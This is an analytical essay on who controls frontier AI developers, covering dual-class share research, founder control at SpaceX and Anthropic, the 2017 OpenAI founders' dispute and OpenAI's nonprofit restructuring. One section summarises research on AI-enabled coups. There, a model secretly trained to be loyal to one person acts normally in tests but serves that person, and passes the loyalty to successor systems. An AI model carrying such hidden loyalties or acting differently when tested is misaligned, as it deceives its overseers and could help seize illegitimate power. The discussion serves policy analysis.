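Part of the disagreement may come from mixing young companies with old ones. In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (2024), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that had listed in the same industry at about the same time. Their data covered American listings from 1980 to 2019.

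At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, against 2.81 for their partners, a premium of about 14%. With further controls, the premium lasted through the sixth year. From the seventh year on, the dual-class companies traded at a discount of about 0.2 in *q*.

The early premium appeared only in companies where a founder younger than 49 held a top position. The later discount appeared mainly where the gap between insiders' votes and their equity had widened. On average, that gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over the first eight years, while insiders' equity fell from 44% to 34%. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is worth most while the company is young, and that her control becomes more harmful as her stake shrinks.

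Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely (2019) found a similar decline among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young dual-class companies were valued at about 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but their profit margins, productivity and innovation declined more as they aged. When mature dual-class companies announced that they would give all shares equal votes, their share prices rose 4.4% more than expected, while similar announcements by young companies had no such effect.

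In *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, argued against letting founders keep special voting rights forever. He compared companies that allowed this with companies whose sunset clauses would end those rights. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with perpetual control traded at a significant discount to the others. He called permanent control a form of "corporate royalty", since founders could pass it to their heirs. Every company in his comparison began with unequal votes, which makes it more useful than a comparison between dual-class and single-class companies. But founders choose whether to accept a sunset clause, and those who accept one may differ in other ways from those who refuse.

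### Why companies with unequal votes are hard to compare

Selection bias arises when the companies that choose a structure already differ from those that don't. Suppose unequal votes lower a company's value by 5%, but only exceptional founders can get investors to accept them, and their companies would otherwise be worth 14% more than the rest. The dual-class companies would then be worth about 8% more than the rest, and a careless researcher would conclude that unequal votes raise value. If weak founders were the keenest to protect themselves, the researcher would instead overstate the harm unequal votes do.

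Pairing similar companies removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Cremers and his co-authors matched companies by industry, assets and profits, but could not match them by the founder's talent or investors' enthusiasm. They accept that a company in great demand among investors may get both a high price and generous terms for its founder.

Founders seem to get extra votes partly because of their bargaining power. Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found that founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of American listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. These companies were more common in industries where private investors had more money to offer, which made it easier for founders to refuse to list on terms they disliked. Founders may demand extra votes because they have a valuable plan or because they want to escape discipline, and investors who badly want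 the shares may agree either way. The structure's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it helps shareholders.

Survivorship bias is a related problem. A comparison made ten years after listing omits companies that have since failed or been acquired. If acquirers buy the best single-class companies, the remaining ones will make single-class companies as a group look worse than they were.

Belgium's treatment of dual-class companies in the 1930s comes closer to an experiment, because the companies did not choose it. They made up half the value of the Belgian stock exchange in 1930. The exchange tried to shame them by printing asterisks beside their names, and parliament abolished the dual-class structure in 1934. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) studied how share prices responded. Shares in companies that had issued unequal votes from the start barely reacted to the asterisks and fell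 slightly on the abolition. Shares in companies that had introduced unequal votes later fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on the abolition. Investors apparently disliked unequal votes mainly where insiders had added them to an existing company. But Adams and Ferreira point out that the researchers did not adjust for the abolition affecting many companies at once, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

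Adams and Ferreira conclude that the evidence on how unequal votes affect company value remains inconclusive, much as they did in a 2008 survey. Bebchuk and Kastiel say that studies consistently link a wide gap between voting power and ownership with lower value and worse decisions. The two conclusions are closer than they sound. Many samples do show a link, but researchers have not shown how much of it unequal votes cause, and it seems to be weaker or reversed in young companies with young founders.

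### How long chief executives stay

If Bebchuk and Kastiel are right, controllers will probably keep their jobs too long. Adams and Ferreira tested this with their new data and found little sign of it. Over the first ten years after listing, the chief executive who took the company public could expect to serve 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Founders lasted about seven weeks longer at dual-class companies, but the margin of error ran from six months less to nine months more.

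Many dual-class companies listed recently and their chief executives are still in office, so averaging only the people who had left would make tenures look too short. Adams and Ferreira therefore estimated the chance of still being in the job in each year, using everyone's service up to the last date in the data. With the same method, they found that founders stay 1.12 years longer than other chief executives over the decade, so the method could detect a difference of that size.

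A smaller study suggests that unequal votes protect chief executives mainly from takeovers. Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman (2025) matched 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar single-class ones. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 at the others. The whole gap came from acquisitions. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones. In both groups, about 7% of chief executives resigned or were replaced by the board in a given year.

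Theorists disagree about whether unequal votes should block the sale of control to a better manager. In a model by Daniel Ferreira, Emanuel Ornelas and John Turner (2015), unequal votes make such a sale easier. A founder knows more about her company than a bidder does and can use that knowledge to hold out for a high price. She has less room to do this if the bidder can buy control without buying most of her equity. But Bebchuk and Kastiel's calculations suggest that when a founder values control for its own sake, she is harder to buy out if she owns less equity. If her stake falls from 25% to 5%, a bidder must offer five times the premium to make up for her lost private benefits. Their account seems closer to frontier AI, where a founder may care more about directing the technology than about the price of her shares.

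Average tenure is also a poor guide to the most secure founders. Only 21 of the founders in Adams and Ferreira's data were still chief executives 11 years after a dual-class listing. Zuckerberg is therefore unusual in having run Meta for 14 years since it listed. Musk's protection is also unusual, because a clause lets only holders of his class of shares remove him. A founder may also do a great deal in six years, and these studies record when chief executives leave but not whether anyone could overrule them before then.

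### From shareholders' losses to other people's

Researchers chose share prices and profits because they wanted to know how unequal votes affect investors. Harm to other people affects those measures only if the company pays for it, perhaps through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. A founder who profitably released a dangerous model and left others to bear the damage would therefore look like a better controller in these data than one who gave up $100 billion of shareholders' money to prevent a disaster.

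The samples also contain very few companies that resemble a frontier AI developer. Many dual-class companies in the 1990s were family newspapers and broadcasters. Even the young technology companies that later replaced them could seldom do damage on the scale people fear from advanced AI. An average over hundreds of such companies cannot show whether Musk or Zuckerberg will be careful with a particular model.

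The life-cycle studies give investors some reason to accept founder control at companies that have only just listed. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so if they followed the average path, their founders' control would not begin to lower their value until about 2033. AI developers may make their most dangerous decisions before then, and the public has no comparable evidence about how founder control affects safety.

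### Whether shareholders would slow a developer down

Many shareholders own small stakes in a wide range of companies, which is the best reason to expect caution from them. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, the heads of two New York pension systems and California's largest public fund, sent their *Letter to SpaceX* before the listing. It explains that nearly all public pension funds hold much of their money in index funds. These buy shares in every company in an index, so the pension funds would almost certainly come to own part of SpaceX whatever they thought of Musk. They could not easily protect their members by selling, which gives them more reason to want a vote.

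Such a fund might also lose from harm that one company does to the rest of the economy. Suppose it owns 1% of every listed company. A developer would gain $50 billion by releasing a model early, but the expected loss to other listed companies from the disruption it might cause is $200 billion. The fund would gain $500 million on the developer and lose an expected $2 billion on its other holdings, so it should vote for delay. A founder with 42% of the developer and no other investments would gain $21 billion from the release. In this example, votes in proportion to ownership would make the developer safer if diversified funds held most of the shares.

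But the same calculation can favour releasing the model sooner. If investors expect it to make other companies more profitable, a fund that owns all of them has an additional reason to want it soon. The calculation also leaves out harm that does not reduce the value of the fund's shares. Widespread job losses could raise profits for years while making many people worse off, including some of the workers whose pensions the fund pays. And if a rival would release a similar model anyway, delaying one developer might cost the fund money without preventing the damage.

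Investors' recent conduct suggests they favour speed over restraint. The pension officials asked SpaceX for equal votes or a sunset on unequal ones, an independent board, a separate chair, access to the courts and independent review of Musk's dealings between his companies, according to the NYC Comptroller. These changes would mainly protect investors from Musk. BlackRock, which manages many of the largest index funds, reportedly ordered $5 billion of the shares. A lawyers' blog post, *SpaceX IPO* (2026), describes big institutions' usual approach to popular listings as "buy now, whine later". SpaceX's shares later rose when the company reported that its capital spending had nearly tripled.

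Investors may also weaken protections that are meant to restrain them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask state attorneys general to loosen their October 2025 agreement. The same article, published before Anthropic listed, reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust that chooses most of its directors. Those who would use such powers have the most money at stake in the developer, and they need not be the diversified funds in the example.

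Who would hold the votes therefore matters a good deal. If every Anthropic share carried one vote, including the stock that now has none, the founders would go from a majority of the votes to about an eighth, and some of the largest investors would gain votes. Those investors might be more or less cautious than the founders, but the rule would give them power either way because of what they own.

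Shareholders would also be slow to act on what they knew. A developer can decide to release a model in days, often based on tests that outsiders have not seen, while shareholders usually elect directors once a year. Their votes would be more useful after a first serious accident, when investors who had pressed for speed might turn cautious, especially if the accident had damaged their other holdings. With equal votes they could replace the directors at the next annual meeting, or sooner if the company's rules allowed it, but at SpaceX they would have to persuade Musk, who controls the vote.

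## The case against any small group controlling frontier AI

People who fear concentrated power think it is dangerous for a few people to be able to direct systems that can do the work of a government or an army, whoever those people are and however well their investors do. One share, one vote would not resolve this concern, because Musk would still control SpaceX if he bought most of the company. Investors would have less to complain about, since he would bear most of the cost of his own mistakes, but control would remain with one person.

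### Musk's terms for a for-profit OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued about control of frontier AI in 2017. They had set up OpenAI as a nonprofit two years earlier, with Musk as a co-chair. By 2017 they thought they would need billions of dollars of computing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever agreed that they should create a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating its terms.

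OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in a post called *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. They show Musk seeking control through shares, board seats and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk seemed fairly immovable on owning 50 to 60% of the equity. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

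Musk proposed that he have the right to appoint four directors, while ordinary shareholders would elect Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as new investors and independent directors joined. He suggested a board of 12, or 16 if the board really ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his appointees would hold a quarter of the seats, which he called the least influence he would be comfortable with. He asked for roughly the same share of the votes at Tesla in 2024.

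But nothing in the email would have forced Musk to give up his majority. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, or six on a board of seven, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept a newcomer out. If his appointees had stayed loyal, he could have held four of the seven seats indefinitely.

Musk could have had all this without super-voting shares. If shareholders had later gained the right to elect the whole board, as they do at most companies, he could have filled every seat with his 50 to 60% of the equity.

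### The objection to "unilateral absolute control"

Sutskever and Brockman had been close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", in which they wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the AGI. They answered that he had shown during the negotiation how much control mattered to him, and that he might choose to keep it as the company made progress.

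Their main argument applied even if Musk had good intentions. He feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared that fear. They thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, especially since they could build one that prevented this.

Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual in it. Staff who resigned at that point would leave the technology under the control of the person they had failed to restrain.

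Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as uneasy about Altman, writing in the email that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They did not understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they also praised him for counterbalancing Musk and for standing his ground on long-term control when they had not. They admitted neglecting the issue because they were thinking about what their own shares might be worth in two or three years.

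Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the emails' time stamps. He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. "Discussions are over," he wrote. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In an earlier account, OpenAI said that Musk had withheld money during the talks and that the investor Reid Hoffman had covered salaries. So Musk had considerable real control over OpenAI while he owned no shares in it.

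Each side has published the evidence that suits it. OpenAI released its 2024 selection of emails while Musk was suing it. In its commentary, OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms because they were contrary to its mission. The emails are less clear-cut. They show that Sutskever and Brockman raised an objection and asked all four to meet that day, and that Musk broke off the talks. When Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's notes in a court filing, OpenAI published longer extracts around the quotations. It also said that in October 2017 Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board.

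The exhibits from the 2026 trial included evidence for both sides. According to The Verge, some showed that Brockman and Sutskever worried about Musk's control, and in others Musk stressed the importance of a nonprofit with a broadly beneficial mission. The emails record what the four men wrote to one another, but they are poor evidence of what Musk would have done with control.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Altman became chief executive as a result of the dispute. Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The founders' distrust therefore continued after Musk left, and others then had to check the power of Altman, whom the founders had relied on to balance Musk.

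### How AI could replace the people a leader needs

A 2017 email mentioned an "AGI dictatorship" without explaining how one might come about. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave an explanation in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately, and they worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies.

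Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems could do their work, a leader could act without them.

A calculation that is not in the Forethought paper shows how much protection this need for other people might provide. Suppose each person needed for an illegal plan has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it, independently of the others. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance is about 82%. Real people influence one another, so one refusal might prompt many more, or fear might keep everyone quiet, but a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

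Replacing people with AI helps a would-be ruler only if the systems obey her. Davidson and his co-authors describe how a leader could openly make AI systems loyal to her rather than to the law or the institution she runs. For example, a chief executive might have the company's AI workforce trained to follow her orders even when the board objects.

A developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, so that it behaves properly in ordinary use and in tests but serves that person when an opportunity arises. If a government then bought the model to run weapons or handle intelligence, it would be giving that work to a system loyal to someone else. AI systems that help to design their successors could pass the loyalty on, so a handful of people might need to train it into a model only once.

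Davidson and his co-authors also fear that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Once AI does most AI research, one company might pull well ahead of everyone else within months. Its leaders could use an unreleased model to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons, while governments and rivals had nothing comparable to respond with.

The argument depends on AI being far more capable and independent than systems that work under close human supervision, but part of the trend toward such AI is visible. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. An engineer who directs and checks that code can still refuse to take part in something illegal. This protection weakens as fewer people understand what the systems are doing, which may happen well before AI could run a company alone.

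A leader who replaced her staff with AI would also put herself at risk, because few people would be left to check whether the systems were obeying her. If they weren't, they might end up with the power she was trying to seize. That risk may deter a cautious leader, but it wouldn't protect the public from a reckless one.

### What votes add to executive power

A chief executive can take most of these steps without owning any shares, because she already runs the company day to day. Voting control matters mainly when someone tries to stop her.

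| Step | What a leader needs to take it | What voting control adds |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff with AI | Authority over hiring and budgets | She can replace directors who object |
| Making systems loyal to her | Authority over training | She can choose directors who will allow it |
| Hiding that loyalty | A few people with access to the training process | Little, unless the board orders an audit |
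| Keeping the best model for a few insiders | Authority over release and internal access | Investors cannot force her to sell or share it |

Hidden loyalties are the hardest for company law to prevent. A few engineers could plant one in a model without their chief executive's knowledge, and changing the number of votes per share would not stop them. Directors can order an outside audit of how the company trained a model, but a controller with something to hide can replace the directors before the auditors finish.

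Voting control matters most for exclusive access, where the fear of concentrated power conflicts with the safety argument for founder control. A founder with enough votes to hold back a dangerous model can also reserve it for her own use. Investors who wanted to sell the model would push her to share it, and one share, one vote would give them more power to insist. People outside the company would find it hard to tell whether she had locked the model away or was using it in private. They would need to know who inside was running it, on how many computers and for what purpose.

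Automation also makes formal control more effective. Staff pressure helped bring Altman back in 2023, and employees could threaten to quit if a controlling founder ordered something dangerous. If AI did their work, that threat would be much weaker, and a founder with 82% of the votes would come much closer to having the full control the charter gives her.

Voting control is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. But it removes one of the few bodies that could dismiss a chief executive while she was preparing one, and it gives her years to prepare.

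### What the heads of AI companies have said

In a June 2023 Bloomberg interview, Sam Altman cited his lack of super-voting shares as a reason to trust OpenAI. He said that he didn't want such shares, that nobody should trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that the board could fire him. He thought control of the board should eventually spread to all of humanity. The board fired him five months later, but he was back within days.

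Altman returned to the subject three years later in *Built for broad benefit*, written with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI did not want to see power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". They said that broadly shared power makes societies more resilient and free, and called for an international organisation that could help to slow frontier development when necessary. Altman published the post as OpenAI announced that it had filed for a stock market listing (Business Today, 2026), so prospective investors were among its readers.

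Altman and Pachocki wrote mostly about access to AI. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and hope that its economic gains will be widely shared. Giving everyone a personal AGI would help against exclusive access if the public got the same systems as OpenAI's staff at about the same time. But using a model does not give a person any say in how the company trains it or whom it obeys. A dozen people could still have the power to change the personal AGIs that a billion people use. The post does not propose who should elect OpenAI's directors or how anyone could remove its chief executive.

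Amodei has been more direct about companies like his own. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 26 January 2026, he ranks those he fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. The companies own data centres, understand the models best and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, perhaps to the point of brainwashing them. He writes that they mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

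He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance can deal with the problem, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise, possibly in their governance documents, to avoid things such as stockpiling military hardware, letting one person use large amounts of computing without accountability, and using their products as propaganda. The promise about computing directly addresses exclusive access. Binding promises would restrict how a chief executive uses the systems, which changing her voting rights alone would not do.

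In February 2026 Amodei told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few people in AI had acquired, almost by accident, according to Fortune (2026). Nine months later Anthropic listed its shares under a structure that lets him and his six co-founders keep most of the general vote.

Anthropic can fairly reply that, unlike at SpaceX, no single founder controls those votes and a trust elects most of the directors. But someone who objects to control by any small group would ask how many people would have to agree before Anthropic misused its models, and seven founders and a few trustees are still very few. By the same reasoning, the 16 directors Musk proposed in 2017 would have been too few to decide the fate of the world, however good their morals.

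### If power moves to the chief executive or the state

Splitting a founder's votes among many shareholders does not give the public control of a frontier system, and it may leave the chief executive freer to redirect the company's AI, because small shareholders supervise her less closely than a large one would.

This reply assumes that the controller and the chief executive are different people. At SpaceX and Meta one person holds both roles, and spreading out the votes would at least let someone else dismiss him. The reply also assumes that dispersed shareholders would stay passive in an emergency. They might, particularly if they learned of the danger only after the chief executive had acted.

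Amodei ranks governments as more dangerous than companies because they already have armies and police. He fears that fully automated weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. If a government wanted such a system to use against its own citizens, a founder whom nobody can remove might refuse to build it, even where a board worried about losing contracts would agree.

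Super-voting shares protect a founder from other shareholders, but not from a law, a court order or soldiers at the data centre. They also mean that a government needs to threaten or persuade only one person, because the other shareholders cannot overrule her. Anyone who relies on a founder to resist the state has to assume that she will want to resist it rather than become its partner, and that the state will respect the company's legal right to refuse. The first assumption looks weak when large AI developers want government contracts, favourable rules and access to electricity.

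### Whether rival companies check one another

Several founders might each control a company without any one of them controlling AI as a whole. If one used an advanced model to break into computer systems or manipulate the public, the others could use their models to detect and resist the attack. By this argument, Musk's power at SpaceX is tolerable because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also have powerful systems.

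OpenAI's founders started from a version of this idea. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When Musk left in 2018, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one. He founded xAI in 2023. The fear that one company would control AI has helped produce more AI companies, and Musk has far more control over his than he would have had on the 16-member board.

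Rivalry protects people only if the rivals stay fairly close. Writing about countries, Amodei expects defences against AI-enabled repression to work only for those with AI of comparable power, and he worries that the leader could use each generation of AI to build the next and pull further ahead. Suppose two companies start level, but one doubles the amount of research its AI can do every four months and the other every six. After two years, the first company's AI can do 64 times as much research as at the start and the second's 16 times as much, a fourfold gap.

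The rivals also need to know what the others are doing and have a reason to intervene. A company may be able to test a competitor's released model, but it cannot easily examine an unreleased one or find out whose instructions that model follows. Even informed rivals may not intervene. Amodei points out that several powers could balance one another abroad while each repressed its own population. Companies could similarly ignore how their rivals treat customers and staff, or they could merge, as SpaceX and xAI did.

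Having more controllers also raises the chance that at least one is bad. If each of five founders independently has a 5% chance of trying to seize power, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With a single controller, the chance of an attempt would be 5%, but perhaps nobody could stop it. Five controllers are therefore safer than one only if the other four would usually stop an attempt. They might well succeed if each had a system nearly as good, but might not if they were a year behind.

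Even when competition works, it gives each company a reason to move faster than it thinks safe. Altman and Pachocki concede that commercial and national incentives to compete are hard to escape. Brockman put the problem more bluntly in a January 2018 email to Musk: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Anyone who relies on competition to prevent a dictatorship must believe that it reduces that danger more than it increases the danger of an accident.

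### A careful controller or a careless market

A defender of founder control may accept all this and still prefer a careful founder to investors who want the model released next month. A premature release may be likely to cause harm soon, while an AI-enabled coup requires systems that may not arrive for years and a leader willing to commit an enormous crime.

Suppose a developer that answers to investors has a 10% chance of causing a disaster by releasing a system too early. A careful controller would reduce that to 4%, but she, or whoever inherits her votes, might use the system to seize power. If the two outcomes were equally bad, her control would make people safer only if the chance of a seizure were below about 6%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with any confidence, and the threshold changes if one outcome is worse. An accident that killed everyone would be worse than almost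 any dictatorship, but many smaller accidents would be less bad than one because people would still be free to change the rules afterwards.

The defender also assumes that people can recognise a careful founder before giving her control. After working closely with Musk and Altman for almost two years, Sutskever and Brockman still could not tell why either man wanted control. Investors reading a prospectus know much less about a founder than they did, and the public knows even less.

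The two knew they might be wrong about Musk, so they asked for a structure that would be safe even if they were. If a company can resist investor pressure without giving any individual lasting control, nobody has to choose between control by a careful founder and control by a careless market. Their email did not describe such a structure. When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it left the nonprofit in charge.

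## Nonprofit control and capped profits at OpenAI

Nonprofit control, in which a charity appoints and removes a for-profit company's directors, appeals to people who trust neither founders nor investors to make the final decisions about frontier AI. A charity has no shareholders and may not pay its surplus to the people who run it, so its directors would have no personal financial stake in whether a dangerous model is halted or released. They also owe a legal duty to the charity's mission, which at OpenAI is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

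But directors with nothing at stake also lose nothing when they are wrong, and a charity has no owners who can vote them out. A mission that broad also doesn't settle hard cases. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI widely is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Two directors equally loyal to the mission could therefore disagree about whether to release a model.

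### The capped-profit company of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In March it announced OpenAI LP, a new "capped profit" company whose investors and employees could make money up to a limit (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which one partner has control and the others receive a share of the profits. The nonprofit was the controlling partner. Investors and staff agreed in writing that the company's first duty was to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

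OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. The investor would keep everything if the stake produced $400 million, but if it produced $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion of that.

Very few investments return a hundred times their cost, so the first cap left investors room for large gains. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor and expected them to be lower. Microsoft, which became its largest backer, was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", presumably meaning the cap for new investors. But The Economist reported in 2023 that an OpenAI rule change would raise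 the 100-times cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would pass 600 times after ten years.

### How the cap differed from control

The cap reduced what investors could gain from moving fast. Nonprofit control determined who decided how fast to move.

Suppose the investor's $10 million stake would be worth $800 million if the company tested a new model for another year. If the company released the model immediately, the stake would have an even chance of being worth $2 billion or nothing. Without a cap, she would expect $1 billion from an immediate release, so she would prefer it. With the cap, she can keep at most $1 billion, so she would expect only $500 million from an immediate release and would prefer to wait.

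The cap has this effect only when the possible gains exceed it. If the possible gains in the example were a tenth as large, she would expect $100 million from releasing the model and $80 million from waiting, and the cap would not change her preference.

The cap also gave the nonprofit a claim on profits, even in 2019, because returns above the cap went to the nonprofit. It would have received nothing from the first investors' stakes if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous sum if OpenAI did extremely well. The nonprofit's directors could not keep this money for themselves. Directors who held stakes in the partnership could make up only a minority of the board, and they could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts.

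The nonprofit's control did not depend on the profit cap. The board could have withheld a model even if investors were entitled to unlimited profits, or released one recklessly even after every investor had reached its cap. Neither nonprofit control nor the cap removed investors' control in practice, because OpenAI still needed their next payment.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI set out to replace the partnership with a public benefit corporation that would issue ordinary shares. Under the plan it published that December, the new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the company's shares and spend the proceeds on charity. The nonprofit would have lost control of the development of AGI.

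The restructuring became urgent in March 2025, when SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank could invest far less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

OpenAI could not change its structure without satisfying the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Her office represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

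A charity must also receive fair value for what it gives up. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. The board unanimously refused, but the offer gave regulators a figure to compare with any price OpenAI proposed. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, argued in interviews that the nonprofit should be paid for control as well as for its claim on profits, and that Musk's offer made a low price harder to defend.

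That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights. These rights would have let the board resist an unwanted buyer and overrule large investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. The nonprofit would have had much the same protection that Musk and Zuckerberg get from super-voting shares.

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Jennings's office says that she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, prompted the decision. Her office has an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also cited its talks with the two officials when it announced the change. The two elected officials therefore seem to have done at least as much to preserve the nonprofit's control as its own directors, who had been ready to give it up.

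### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

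| | Who controls the board | Limit on investors' returns | What the nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI LP, from 2019 | The nonprofit | 100 times for the first investors, negotiated for later ones | Everything above the caps |
| December 2024 plan | Not the nonprofit | None | Shares in the company |
| OpenAI Group, from October 2025 | The Foundation | None | 26% of the shares, and possibly more later |

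The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only it holds. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between Bonta and OpenAI, these shares carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company, to change its stated mission or, with some exceptions, to issue other shares that vote for directors. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did but could not appoint any directors.

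Both states say the Foundation has "sole" power to appoint directors, but neither describes its power to remove them as "sole". Stockholders might therefore also be able to remove a director, although the Foundation would choose the replacement. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) call the Foundation's control over the board "almost complete". They lead organisations in a coalition that has campaigned for stricter terms.

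Critics also think the nonprofit gave up too much money. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the claims on future profits and exchanged them for about a quarter of the company. Whether that was a bad trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion. If the company were eventually worth $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and would have about $208 billion under the new ones, ignoring later dilution. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and would have $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The old terms would be better for the nonprofit if the company were worth more than about $1.35 trillion.

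OpenAI also gave the Foundation a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

By removing the cap, OpenAI let investors once again keep all their gains from faster development. If outsiders are right that the earliest investors bought in at a valuation of $3 billion or less, the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion was at least 167 times as high. Later share sales had diluted their stakes, but their returns were probably close to the cap or past it, so OpenAI abolished the cap at about the time it would have begun to affect them.

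### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This goes well beyond the balancing the law requires of a public benefit corporation.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own tests. OpenAI had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

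Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the two officials to block the deal, called the mission-only duty and the committee's power "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

Both depend on how people use them. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the company's articles of incorporation do not define a safety or security decision. If the directors treat the timing of a release as a commercial matter, they can weigh profits again. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates, rather than the committee, decides whether to release it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. To intervene, the committee has to learn of a problem in time and then choose to act. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs, and a company releasing many models a year can easily outpace them.

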